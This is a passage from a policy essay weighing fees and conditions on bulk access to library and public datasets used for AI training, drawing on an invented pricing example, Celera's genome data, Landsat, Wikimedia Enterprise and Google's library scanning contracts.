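His answer also depends on the open layer staying open. Dash (2026), a technology blogger, writes that open interfaces are "rapidly being locked down", partly because of abuse by language models, and that more than 60% of research projects on Twitter stalled or ended after it closed its free interface. Twitter, a company, had its own reasons for closing, but crawlers are also putting pressure on public institutions. In Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity*, Open Future acknowledges that gating previously public information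 is tempting because it promises quick relief, even to organisations strongly committed to openness. If a library cut its interface's limit from one book every ten seconds to one a minute, Marwa would wait more than three days for her 5,000 books, even if the library's bulk terms stayed the same.

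## Payment and its effect on reuse

A registration form takes a user a few minutes to fill in, but a fee can deter them permanently. Supplying that user with a copy would cost the steward almost nothing, though someone still has to pay for creating the dataset.

Economists often recommend differentiated charging, in which different classes of user pay different prices for the same data. A museum does this when it lets students in for half price. If each class pays no more than the data is worth to it, the steward can recover its costs without turning anyone away.

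### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a library spends €900,000 on scanning old books, correcting the text and checking the rights. Extra copies of the resulting corpus cost nothing. A thousand researchers would pay at most €200 each for it, thirty small firms at most €10,000 each, and three large firms at most €400,000 each. The corpus is worth making because these users together would pay up to €1.7 million, of which the large firms account for €1.2 million.

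| Arrangement | Who gets the corpus | Value to users | Who covers the €900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free for all, with public funding | All 1,033 users | €1.7 million | Taxpayers |
| One price for all (€300,000) | 3 large firms | €1.2 million | The large firms |
| €300,000 for every firm, free for researchers | 1,000 researchers and 3 large firms | €1.4 million | The large firms |
| €300,000 for large firms only | All 1,033 users | €1.7 million | The large firms |

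The single price has to be €300,000 because no lower price covers the cost. At €200 everybody would buy, but the library would collect only €206,600. At €10,000 it would lose the researchers and still collect only €330,000.

Charging every firm while giving researchers free access is the simplest form of a non-commercial rule. It covers the cost, but all thirty small firms go without the data and lose €300,000 of value. The library gains nothing by excluding them, because none would have paid the fee.

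Charging only the large firms gives everyone the corpus and yields a benefit after costs of €800,000, the same as free access. With public funding, taxpayers spend €900,000 and three large firms take most of the resulting value, which is the outcome Paul Keller objects to. With the fee, each of those firms pays €300,000 for something worth €400,000 to it. If the government would have paid anyway, the fee's only advantage is fairness, and the library has to find out which firms are large. Otherwise, the corpus might not exist without the fee.

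The €200 that the researchers would pay probably understates what the public loses when those researchers go without the data. Their budgets are often small, and the figure leaves out the benefit of their findings to everybody else.

Setting the large-firm fee is also harder than in the example, where the library knows what each user would pay. Suppose one of the large firms values the corpus at only €250,000. It refuses the fee, so the library collects €600,000 and loses a customer who would have paid something. Bargaining with each firm could avoid this, but it would give every firm a reason to understate what the data is worth to it. Classifying mid-sized firms is another problem. A firm that values the corpus at €50,000 would refuse the fee if it were classed as large, but would get the data for free if it were classed as small.

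If one large firm gets the corpus from a researcher who reposted it, no user loses anything, but the library collects €600,000 instead of €900,000. To recover the full cost from the other two large firms, it would have to charge them €450,000 each, which is more than the corpus is worth to them. Even at €400,000 each, it would be €100,000 short. If it keeps the fee for those two firms at €300,000 each, it can break even only by charging the small firms €10,000 each, which is all the data is worth to them.

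With public funding, the same leak would cost the library nothing. A scheme that relies on three payers therefore needs the no-resharing condition far more than an ordinary open dataset does, and depends on how well the steward can enforce it. The library has usually spent the money by the time a copy leaks, so the shortfall reduces what it can spend on the next corpus.

### Celera's genome data

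The closest real-world test of such a scheme comes from genetics. Between 2001 and 2003, an American company, Celera, charged for access to parts of the human genome while a public project sequenced the same genes and released the sequences for free.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories followed the "Bermuda rules", which required them to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, formed in 1998 to finish sooner and build commercial databases. It proposed to release data every three months. When the public project objected, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

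*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) describes the terms Celera set when it published its draft genome in 2001. Anyone who agreed not to commercialise or redistribute the data could view it on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish their results. Celera also sold access to larger institutions. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, while universities and non-profit institutes paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Any company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence.

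The drug companies paid even though everyone knew that the public project would have sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it."

#### How Williams measured the effect

Celera was at first the only source for 1,682 (about 6%) of the 27,882 genes studied by Williams, an economist. Each of them became free for everyone once the public project had sequenced it too, so Williams could compare research on genes with and without Celera's conditions. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers on its links to human traits and diseases, checked whether scientists had found such a link, and looked for a diagnostic test on the market. The final version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013.

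The simplest comparison is with 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had attracted as much work as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

Those two totals are probably too high. The public project had started with genes of known medical importance, so the genes left to Celera may have been less promising from the start. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33.

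To deal with this problem, Williams followed the same genes over time. The number of new papers about a gene jumped in the first year after the gene became free and stayed at the higher level. This suggests that scientists had not been holding back finished papers until the conditions ended, which would have produced a short burst followed by a fall.

The last test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year. The two groups therefore differed mainly in how long Celera's conditions had applied. The yearly number of papers about the later group soon caught up with the earlier group. Scientists remained less likely to have linked the later genes to a trait or disease, but the gap was statistically significant in only some years. The results were consistent with scientists permanently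 losing a year of research for each extra year of conditions.

Across the tests, Williams estimates that Celera's conditions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Murray and colleagues' study of genetically engineered mice, which Williams cites, found an effect of similar size. After DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended, citations to the affected papers rose by 20% to 40%.

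#### Why free access did not protect academic research

Celera's conditions held science back even though the company formally placed no limits on academic research. Williams talked to researchers and found that some were unsure what they had agreed to. One did not know whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others may have avoided Celera's genes because they hoped their research would lead to a product. The line between academic and commercial work was particularly unclear during the biotechnology boom.

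Companies had different reasons to hesitate. To negotiate a licence, a company had to tell Celera what it had discovered, and Celera, which was developing its own products, could have used the idea. Companies also seem to have negotiated mostly after making a discovery. By then they had spent the research money, so Celera could demand a larger share of the profit. In a perfect market they would have agreed on terms before the discovery, but Williams cites figures showing that only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed that early.

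The academics' doubts also apply to AI datasets. Harvard's terms for its digitised books are similar, so a graduate student who wants to share some of the files with a colleague faces much the same question as Williams's geneticist.

#### What Celera can show about AI data

The size of the effect, estimated at 20% to 30%, does not carry over to AI data. A scientist studying Huntington's disease needs the sequence of a particular gene, whereas a developer training a general language model can replace one set of books with another. Conditions on a single corpus should therefore block less work than Celera's did, but they may do as much harm to a scholar who needs a particular collection, such as the Greek texts in the Harvard books.

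Celera also combined conditions that a steward could impose separately. Its customers had to accept a ban on redistribution, pay for access and negotiate again over anything they wanted to sell. Williams's study cannot separate the harm caused by each condition. Charging a few large firms a published fee, with no claim on their later products, would avoid the worst bargaining problems. Celera had no free tier for small companies, so it resembles the third arrangement in the invented example more than the fourth.

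On the other hand, Celera's conditions lasted two years at most. A library could keep its conditions for much longer, which could do more harm.

Even within genetics, the study's findings have two limits. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on other genes instead, so total research may have fallen by less than 20% to 30%. Williams also compares Celera's genes with genes that were free from the beginning, not with genes that nobody had sequenced. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. If Celera caused that change, it may have brought forward research on all genes, including its own.

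The study gives good evidence that free data leads to more research than the same data under Celera's conditions. Its most important limitation for conditional access is that it does not show what happens when the choice is between conditional data and no data. A library with a grant that already covers its scanning should take the result as a warning against adding conditions, but the result is much less relevant to a library that cannot scan anything without fees.

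A steward could produce better evidence by lifting the conditions from a random half of its collection a year before the rest and comparing how people use the two halves. The Institutional Data Initiative would be well placed to try this because it has said that its conditions are temporary.

#### Paying for data so that everyone gets it

Williams suggests that the public might have been better off if a government or another buyer had paid Celera a lump sum and released the gene data to everyone, instead of Celera charging fees for it.

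In the early 1990s, firms were building private collections of gene fragments and selling access to competitors. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million in 1993 for exclusive access to one collection. Merck instead announced in September 1994 that it would give an initial $10 million to researchers at Washington University and elsewhere to sequence gene fragments and put them in public databases. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* reports that these researchers were soon publishing fragments as fast as anyone in the private sector, which kept other companies from claiming them.

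Merck gained from free data because it wanted to develop drugs without paying for the genes. AI companies could have a similar motive for sponsoring open collections, and some have made unrestricted gifts to support work on the Harvard books. With donations, nobody has to separate commercial users from non-commercial ones, but each company would rather let another one pay. In the invented example, no large firm would fund the corpus alone, because it costs €900,000 and is worth only €400,000 to each firm.

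### When public data became free

Governments have also stopped charging for some data. The US Geological Survey used to charge about $600 for each image from Landsat 7, one of a series of satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. It sold about 25,000 Landsat images in 2001, its best year for sales. In 2008 it decided to give away the whole Landsat archive, and by 2010 users were downloading more than two million images a year.

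Download counts overstate the growth in useful work, because people are less selective about free images than about $600 ones. Computers and internet connections also improved over the same period. But free images made new kinds of research possible. *High-Resolution Global Maps of 21st-Century Forest Cover Change* (2013), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Google and elsewhere, used 654,178 Landsat images to map where the world had lost and gained forest. At $600 each, the images would have cost about $390 million.

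Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science*, found that easier access to Landsat led to more and better research, and that scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately.

European studies of maps, weather records and similar public data show a similar pattern. The consulting firm Deloitte examined 21 cases for the European Commission in its *Pricing of Public Sector Information Study* (2011). Where public bodies had cut their charges to the cost of copying or to nothing, the number of users grew by 1,000% to 10,000%. These percentages are so large partly because some of these bodies had few customers before.

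Denmark made its official address data free under an agreement reached in 2002. A Danish government agency later estimated that the agreement brought about €62 million in benefits between 2005 and 2009 and cost about €2 million. Addresses are unusually useful because delivery firms, emergency services and map makers all need the same list.

*Does Marginal Cost Pricing of Public Sector Information Spur Firm Growth?* (Koski, 2011) compared the growth of about 14,000 architecture and engineering firms in 15 countries. Firms in countries that offered basic geographic data free or at the cost of copying grew about 15% more per year than firms in countries that tried to recover the full cost. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for the difference, and large firms did not grow any faster. Countries with free or cheap data may also differ in other ways that help small firms, so the 15% is better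 evidence of which firms benefit than of how much they benefit.

None of these cases tested a fee for large firms only. In most of them, a public body dropped a charge that had applied to small users too, and taxpayers made up the lost income. The cases are strong evidence against charging everyone, but weaker evidence against charging only a few very large companies. Koski's result gives some support to charging large companies, since the large firms did not seem to need the lower price to grow.

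The forest-mapping project used Google's staff and computers. If large companies had been required to pay for the images, the steward would have had to decide whether this was a university project with corporate help or a Google project with academic authors. A fee based on the number of images could have prevented the project.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Anyone may copy and reuse Wikipedia's text under its open licence, so the service sells fast and reliable delivery.

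Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) describes three ways to get the content. A customer can request the newest version of a single article, download all of Wikipedia in any language as a file that Wikimedia updates hourly, or receive edits as they happen. The service also provides tables, references and citations in machine-readable form. Scrapers often make mistakes when extracting these from ordinary web pages. Paying customers get very high speeds and volumes, and a contract that guarantees service quality.

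In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. Google was already a partner, as were several much smaller organisations, such as the search engine Ecosia and Pleias, a French company that trains AI models on open data. Customers can ask to stay anonymous, so the public list may be incomplete.

Individuals and organisations with modest needs can use a free tier of Enterprise. Keller says the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has had free access from the beginning. People who prefer not to use Enterprise can still read Wikipedia, query its public interface or download the free copies that the foundation has long published.

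Wikimedia Enterprise made its first annual profit in the year to June 2025:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Profit or loss | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |

At the end of that year it had 13 commercial customers on the paid tier, including organisations that were trying out the service and some that contributed in kind, so dividing the revenue by 13 would not give a typical price. Staff cost $2.1 million and internet hosting less than $0.5 million. Selling free content mostly requires employing people to package it, support customers and negotiate contracts.

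The profit repaid about $3.2 million of losses from the earlier years and left a total surplus of $646,000. The revenue was only 4% of the foundation's income, and most of the rest comes from donations. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, was still urging AI companies to "pay their fair share" because "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money".

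Libraries would find this business difficult to copy. Wikipedia changes every minute, so companies that run search engines or chatbots have a reason to keep paying for the newest version. A developer who has downloaded a book from 1890 has no reason to subscribe, because the book does not change. A library could sell newly scanned books or better text recognition, but it would need many such improvements to keep customers for years, and somebody to cover the early losses. Keller writes for Open Future that it is an open question whether the model could bring in meaningful returns from European heritage data, and that institutions would have to act together to find out.

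#### Whether paying customers stop scraping

Keller argues that companies use a good bulk service because it is more efficient than scraping, whatever they think of their obligations. Enterprise says its contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping on Wikimedia's public servers, but its financial report gives no figure for the reduction.

Wikimedia's paid service, Enterprise, has clearly not stopped all companies from scraping. It had been running for two years when crawler traffic to Wikimedia's media files began to grow sharply, and in October 2026 the foundation was still complaining about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was not on the list of partners published in January, though it could be an anonymous customer. Enterprise may well have kept some companies from scraping, and the load might have been worse without it.

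#### Why both sides cite it

Keller counts Wikimedia Enterprise as conditional access because it charges large companies for heavy use and gives at least one public-interest organisation the same kind of service for free. His critics, Dave Hansen and Farzaneh Badii, approve of the arrangement because companies that refuse to pay have lost nothing.

Wikimedia can mostly separate paying from non-paying users without checking who they are, because it uses what economists call versioning. The seller offers a basic version and a better one, and customers choose between them. A company that needs hourly updates pays for them, while a student who can wait uses the basic version for free. Wikimedia therefore does not have to define a large company or ask what the data is for. In the invented example, the library had to know which three firms were large because it was selling everyone the same file.

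Access to the service depends partly on who requests it. The Internet Archive gets free access because of the kind of organisation it is. Wikimedia also reviews everyone who wants the paid tier for possible human-rights risks, so it could reach different decisions about two companies that want the same service. Wikipedia's content remains open.

Keller accepts Badii's distinction between charging for a new service and restricting access to something people already had, and says his framework respects it. Bulk files of digitised books are often new, so a library that offers them only on conditions has not withdrawn anything. But a company that turns down Wikimedia's contract can still get the complete encyclopedia in bulk, while under Keller's framework a large company that turns down a library's terms gets only single items and a rate-limited interface. Hansen and Badii can support Wikimedia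 Enterprise without accepting this restriction.

### Whether income rewards restriction

In his essay for Authors Alliance, Hansen objects that seeking payment from AI companies gives archives "a financial incentive to restrict access in order to preserve their bargaining position". An archive has nothing to bargain with if its collection is already free online. Terms of service on a public website would not help much, because companies could ignore them. The archive would have to limit everyone's access before it could charge for it.

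Hansen sees signs of this thinking in the University of Virginia's protocol for archives, which mentions "revenue sharing arrangements" and "competitive advantage". He acknowledges that archives need money. Many universities are cutting budgets and looking for new income. Libraries once gave Google access to their books in return for scans they could never have afforded to make, and he understands why some now hope for a similar bargain with AI companies.

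The invented example shows how strong the temptation could be. If the library gives its corpus to everyone, it collects nothing. If it restricts the corpus and charges the three large firms, it collects €900,000, or €1.2 million if it could charge them the full amount the corpus is worth to them. A director who has to save jobs may find reasons to delay a free release, or to slow down the public interface so that the paid file looks more attractive. Versioning creates the same temptation, because the paid version sells better when the free one is worse.

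Keller replies that contributions from large companies should only cover costs and are "not a revenue strategy". In his earlier paper for Open Future, he also argued that they should subsidise free use by researchers. Published tiers would remove the bargaining that worries Hansen, since an archive that charges every large company the same amount gains nothing by holding out for a better offer.

This answers part of the objection. A limit based on costs would stop the library from raising its fees from €900,000 to €1.2 million. But the library could still collect €900,000 by restricting the corpus, so it would still have a reason to do so.

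The limit also depends on what counts as a cost. Keller includes the bulk service, the digitisation behind it, the care of the data and a contribution to the commons in general. Almost any library could spend €1.2 million on those. Counting only the bulk service would make the limit much easier to check, but the charges would not cover scanning. The same choice arises in EU rules on charges for public data. Wikimedia Enterprise, an example that both sides admire, earned nearly twice what it spent in the year to June 2025. That would exceed a limit based only on its own costs, but not one that included the cost of running Wikipedia.

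The Wikimedia Foundation has a different safeguard, a policy formalised in May 2025 that limits Enterprise to 30% of the foundation's revenue so that most of the money continues to come from small donations. A museum could adopt a similar cap, publish its costs and income, and promise minimum speeds for the free interface so that nobody could quietly slow it down.

The conditions could also end once the fees have covered the cost of the collection. The library would then have no long-term income to protect. Several of Celera's customers paid millions of dollars for early access to its gene data, even though they knew the data would be free within two years, so large firms might not all wait for the conditions to end.

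## The argument from concentrated power

A library that stops charging once it has recovered the cost of scanning treats the fee only as a way to pay its bills. Many supporters of conditional access want more than that. They think free data makes the largest technology companies even stronger, so stewards should put conditions on those companies whether or not they need the money. The argument has four premises:

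1. When everyone has equal access to data, each user benefits in proportion to its computing power, staff and capital.
2. Unconditional access to valuable data therefore adds to the lead of a few firms.
3. Conditions on those firms would reduce their lead or return some of their gain.
4. The steward is entitled to impose the conditions.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2010 Michael Gurstein, a Vancouver researcher who studied how communities use computers, wrote about the digitisation of land records in Bangalore, which let anyone look up who owned a plot. Companies and well-off people used the records to find gaps and mistakes in poor people's titles, then paid lawyers and surveyors to challenge those titles. Poor owners had the same access but could not afford lawyers. Gurstein concluded that people's ability to benefit was "directly proportional" to the resources they already had.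 Clift (2010) circulated a long extract from his account on an open-government mailing list.

Gurstein (2011) wanted governments to help more people use the data, not to restrict it. He expected cheaper internet access, training and plainer language to prevent a "Data Divide".

Slee (2012) argued in *Seeing Like a Geek* that when data becomes free, the skills and equipment needed to use it become more valuable, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. Slee added that a few large firms tend to dominate markets for information products because extra copies cost almost nothing. Slee complained that open-data rules forbid governments to favour local or non-commercial users, and called for experiments with "selective provision of data".

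Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski made the idea well known in 2021 with *The Paradox of Open*, the essay that launched their think tank, Open Future. They called openness "both a challenge to and an enabler of concentrations of power". They argued that open licences had weakened publishers and film studios, but that the same free materials now helped "those with the best means to make use of them", above all the big internet platforms. The essay proposed public alternatives to those platforms, not fees for data. In Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), they reported that open-data and open-licensing activists were divided over whether to address these imbalances of power at all. The European Commission has since adopted similar reasoning in a proposal on public data.

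### Who gains most from equal access

Some evidence supports Gurstein's claim. In a later post, Gurstein cited a study of WriteToThem, a British website for contacting elected representatives. Its users were twice as likely as other British internet users to have a higher degree, and twice as likely to have a high income. But the study also found that low-income groups, including unemployed people, were well represented.

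Other evidence contradicts this argument. When satellite images became easier to get, scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately. Cheap map data helped small architecture and engineering firms grow but had no effect on large ones. An architect can use a map on an ordinary computer, so the map was the main thing the small firms lacked.

Training a large language model is different because it also takes a great deal of computation. A common estimate is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens of text. If a developer with a fixed computing budget receives ten times as much text, it can use all of it only by training a model one-tenth the size. A company with ten times the computing power can train on all the text without shrinking its model.

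The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* points out that AI companies own and control the enormous resources that large-scale AI requires. The claim that the best-equipped users gain most is therefore convincing for training large models, but much less convincing for research, search tools or adapting an existing model.

### Whether the lead grows

Even if a large firm gains more than its rival, its lead does not necessarily grow. In a hypothetical example, the value of a firm's AI product equals its capacity (computing power and staff) multiplied by its data. A large firm has a capacity of 10 and 100 units of data, while its rival has a capacity of 1 and 10 units. A library then releases 50 units of data to everybody.

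| | Large firm | Rival | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 100 to 1 |
| After the release | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 | 25 to 1 |

The large firm gains ten times as much as its rival, in proportion to its capacity. The difference between them grows, but the ratio falls by three-quarters. The difference matters more if the large firm can spend its extra profit on computers or lobbying. If customers are choosing between the two products, the ratio may matter more, because the rival has become a more serious competitor.

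In this model, releasing new data lowers the ratio whenever the large firm already had more data than its rival, but releasing data that was the rival's main advantage raises it. If the rival has 100 units of data that nobody else has and the large firm has 10, both products are worth 100. Once the rival's data becomes public, the large firm's product is worth 1,100 and the rival's is still worth 100.

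Something similar happened in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to research by Bhuvaneswari Raman that Slee describes. Small property developers there relied on knowing the history of local land and the people who owned it. After the state digitised its land records, larger firms lobbied for open access to them and then displaced the small developers. The same concern applies to the speech recordings discussed earlier, since a local firm's knowledge of a language may be its only advantage over a global company.

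Openness was only one cause of harm in Tamil Nadu. The state also decided that courts would accept only the digital records as evidence, so Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) lost land claims based on older documents. They would have lost those claims even if the state had charged for the new records. Downes replied to Gurstein that keeping land records on paper could not have helped the poor, because "the less open the data the wealthier you have to be" to benefit from it.

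James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University and a founding board member of Creative Commons, made a similar point in *Misunderestimating openness*, a response to Keller and Tarkowski. He agreed that powerful companies benefit from open resources but asked whether they would benefit even more from closed ones. He expected data to become a major source of inequality between companies, and thought open datasets would make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

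### What small developers lack

In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) write that a shortage of good public datasets favours companies that own data or can buy it, but also that openness can disproportionately serve the companies with the most resources. Both claims can be true, depending on whether a small developer is short of data or computing power.

Legal risk is one reason to think data matters, because text that is clearly legal to use is worth more to a developer who could not survive a lawsuit. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists AI resources that disappeared after copyright complaints, including a widely used set of mathematics problems, the Books3 dataset and the Dutch language model GEITje. Many of the people affected were independent developers or small research groups, who lost what they had invested. Anthropic, by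 contrast, could afford a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books.

Langlais and colleagues assembled Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under open licences. The text comes from sources that ordinary web collections mostly miss. When they compared it with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, less than 2% of the pages overlapped. Large firms can use Common Corpus too, but a small firm would struggle to find and check this material by itself.

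In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer can do with open text alone. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile, the other large open collection, using one trillion tokens for one model and two trillion for the other. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but were trained on unlicensed text.

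This is good evidence that open text can replace unlicensed text at that scale. It does not show that a small developer can catch up with the leaders, because Meta released those Llama models in 2023 and by 2025 they were far behind the best models. Langlais and colleagues report that recent well-documented models used between 14 and 36 trillion tokens, or 7 to 18 times as much as Common Corpus contains.

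More text alone would not close that gap. Alibaba trained the smallest model in its Qwen 3 series, with only 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 50% more than the larger of the two Common Pile training runs. Even with free access to the text, a developer who could barely afford that Common Pile run could not afford to train this small model on 36 trillion tokens.

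Small developers therefore lack both data and computing power, and which matters more depends on what they are making. A lack of legal text may be the main obstacle for someone training a modest model or adapting an existing one. Free data also helps someone trying to match the leading models, but they are likely to run out of computing power first. Nobody seems to have compared large and small developers before and after the release of a major dataset, which would be the best test of whether open data increases the leaders' advantage.

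### Google's contracts with European libraries

Conditions on commercial use can also strengthen a large firm. In 2010 Google began signing agreements with European libraries to scan their public-domain books. *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* (Arends, de Bont and Rosenberg, 2024) examines the published contracts of the British Library and the National Library of the Netherlands, and draws on interviews with library staff and a former Google employee. Open Future asked for the study but had no editorial influence on it.

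The British Library promised at least 250,000 volumes and the Dutch library at least 160,000. Google paid for the scanning, while the libraries moved the books, described them and stored the files. Each side received its own digital copy, but on different terms:

| | Google's copy | The library's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Google may use, license or sell public-domain books | Only with Google's written permission |
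| Research | Google decides | Allowed if non-commercial |
| Bulk downloads | Google decides | The library must restrict them |
| Reading single books | Google must offer the full text free | The library may offer it free |

The restrictions on the libraries' copies resemble conditional access because researchers can use the books but companies need permission. But the permission must come from Google, which can use the same books for its own AI models. The former employee said Google's position was that other companies could wait 15 years or scan the books themselves. Few companies can afford to scan them. The libraries said no other company had offered to fund a similar project.

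The librarians objected strongly to calling the contracts "exclusive". They were free to arrange other scanning projects and could still supply researchers, and they said companies rarely, if ever, asked for the whole collection. But companies may not ask for something they know they cannot have. Arends and colleagues tried to interview AI developers about this but were unable to. They also found that the scans would need further processing before anyone could train a model on them.

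The end date of the restrictions is unclear. Arends and colleagues give 2025 as the latest date, but also write that the 15 years begin when Google delivers a copy, so restrictions on books delivered later would end later. Most of the libraries intended to renew their contracts. In April 2026, COMMUNIA's *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* estimated that Europe would have at least two million fewer restricted books if exclusive rights ended after ten years. Under EU law, ten years is the normal limit, but not a strict one. COMMUNIA also says that some early agreements never expire and that confidentiality clauses stop libraries from discussing them.

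If a book contains about 200,000 tokens, two million books contain 400 billion. That is 1% to 3% of the text used for the recent models that Langlais and colleagues describe, but a fifth of the size of Common Corpus, before allowing for overlap. A rival that relies on open text would gain proportionally much more from the release of these books than a leading company would, and Google would gain no new text.

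Under Keller's proposal, unlike these contracts, the libraries would set the conditions and charge every large company. But Google would not need to pay for books it had already scanned, while its competitors would. Any company that copied a collection before the steward introduced conditions would have the same advantage, so introducing conditions late can protect the companies that copied first.

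Large companies are still looking for new material. In *The Ideological Storm*, Metz describes being invited by Google to have Emory University join its book-scanning project. Meta contacted a colleague about the university's special collections. A library that agrees to such a deal could avoid creating another advantage like Google's by keeping the right to give the scans to anyone.

### Limiting power and sharing revenue

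Supporters of conditional access often want to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful and to have those companies help pay for the data. In Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), for instance, Keller supports higher fees for very large firms, both to address imbalances of power and possibly to raise income for public institutions.

These aims can conflict, because a steward that sells data to a company to raise money gives up the chance to weaken that company by withholding the data. In the example with the large firm and its rival, withholding the library's 50 units from the large firm alone would leave its product worth 1,000 and the rival's worth 60, a ratio of about 17 to 1. If the large firm pays for the data, the ratio is 25 to 1, the same as if everyone gets it free.

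A fee would matter more if it took a large share of the company's money. In the earlier library corpus example, each large firm paid €300,000, while Anthropic's copyright settlement was several thousand times as large. A one-time payment also does not raise the cost of serving another customer or training another model, so it gives the company little reason to change its behaviour.

Raising the fee would not solve this problem, because no condition can cost a company more than the data is worth to it. If the corpus is worth €400,000 to a company and the library asks for €1 million, the company will refuse. It loses that €400,000 benefit, and the library collects nothing. Conditions can seriously weaken a company only if the data is very valuable to it and has no good substitute. That might be true of the only large collection of recordings in a particular language, but probably not of one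 library's English novels.

Stewards could increase their influence by acting together, since a company would then have fewer alternatives. But anyone outside the group can undermine that influence by releasing similar material for free. In an essay on rules for AI data, Vincent imagines writers negotiating collectively with an AI company while a well-meaning research group releases free textbooks on the same subjects. The company no longer needs the writers' work, and the price of that work could fall to zero. The same could happen to libraries if another institution released similar books under an open licence.

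Fees have a better chance of sharing revenue. A few hundred thousand euros can pay for scanning and checking more books, even if the sum makes no difference to the companies that pay it. The library could also reduce the gap between companies by spending the money on helping small developers, though a typical fee would buy very little of the computing power needed to compete with the leaders.

### Firms with legal departments

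Dave Hansen objects in his essay for Authors Alliance that conditions could help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that any organisation with a legal department can handle formal agreements and payment negotiations, but that such a system would be "prohibitive for almost everyone else". A contract that takes a week to review is a minor expense for a company with a hundred lawyers, but it may lead a two-person firm to give up on the dataset.

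Keller's published tiers and automatic free access would answer much of this, at least for a small developer that clearly qualified.

Even simple conditions become a burden when a developer needs many datasets. Kandpal and colleagues combined 30 sources in the Common Pile, leaving out everything under a non-commercial licence, and released the result for anyone to download. If all 30 stewards had imposed conditions and banned resharing, nobody could have published the combined collection. Every small developer would have had to apply to all 30 and repeat the cleaning, even if access were free. A large company could have assigned a team to the work and kept the result to itself.

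Stewards could reduce the burden by accepting one registration for all their collections and letting approved users share cleaned versions with each other. That would require a common list of approved users and someone to maintain it.

Fees could also fall on the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. A serious competitor needs staff and computing power, so it may count as large long before it catches up. A flat fee of €300,000 would be 0.3% of revenue for a company with revenue of €100 million, but only 0.0003% for one with €100 billion. Stewards could charge a percentage of revenue or set the threshold high enough to exempt the challenger. But if only a handful of companies pay, the library loses a large part of its income each time one refuses.

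### Whether the steward may ask for payment

Keller justifies the fees by reciprocity, the principle that those who benefit greatly from a shared resource should help maintain it. In his reply to Hansen and Badii for Open Future, he describes heritage collections as the result of decades of public investment. He argues that the collections become a "one-way input for private value extraction" if a few rich companies can copy them without conditions. He thinks Hansen relies too heavily on the traditional values of libraries, because libraries have never before faced copying on this scale by such wealthy users.

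One reply is that if taxes funded the scanning, a fee makes the public pay for it twice. This is a strong objection to charging ordinary readers. It is a weaker objection to charging a global company that may have paid little tax in the country that scanned the books, although some of the company's customers live there and might benefit from a better product.

Keller draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks the public should share in the gains because it paid. Governments used a similar argument long before the dispute over AI. Replying to Gurstein's essay on the open-government mailing list, Content Research (2010) noted that governments had defended charging professional users by saying that free data would unfairly subsidise the rich.

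Copyright raises a further difficulty. A publisher can print a cheap edition of a novel whose copyright has expired without paying the author's heirs or the library that preserved it, and it is not obvious why an AI company should owe more. Owning the paper copy does not give the library ownership of the words. The Open Data Directive allows temporary exclusive rights, but it also states that "public domain material should stay in the public domain once it is digitised".

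Keller answers that the fee pays for a new service, not for the right to use the words. He would allow conditions on bulk access only where the institution provides clear additional value, such as a prepared dataset. A company that requests such a dataset is asking for the work of preparing it, so it is reasonable for the company to contribute to the cost. Charging for the scanning itself is harder to justify where taxpayers have already paid for it, and easier where the library depends on fees to scan more books.

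This justification works better for sharing costs than for limiting power. Providing a useful file does not give a library the authority to decide that a company has become too powerful, and a library lacks the staff to investigate. A competition authority has legal powers to investigate such claims, and the company can challenge its decision in court.

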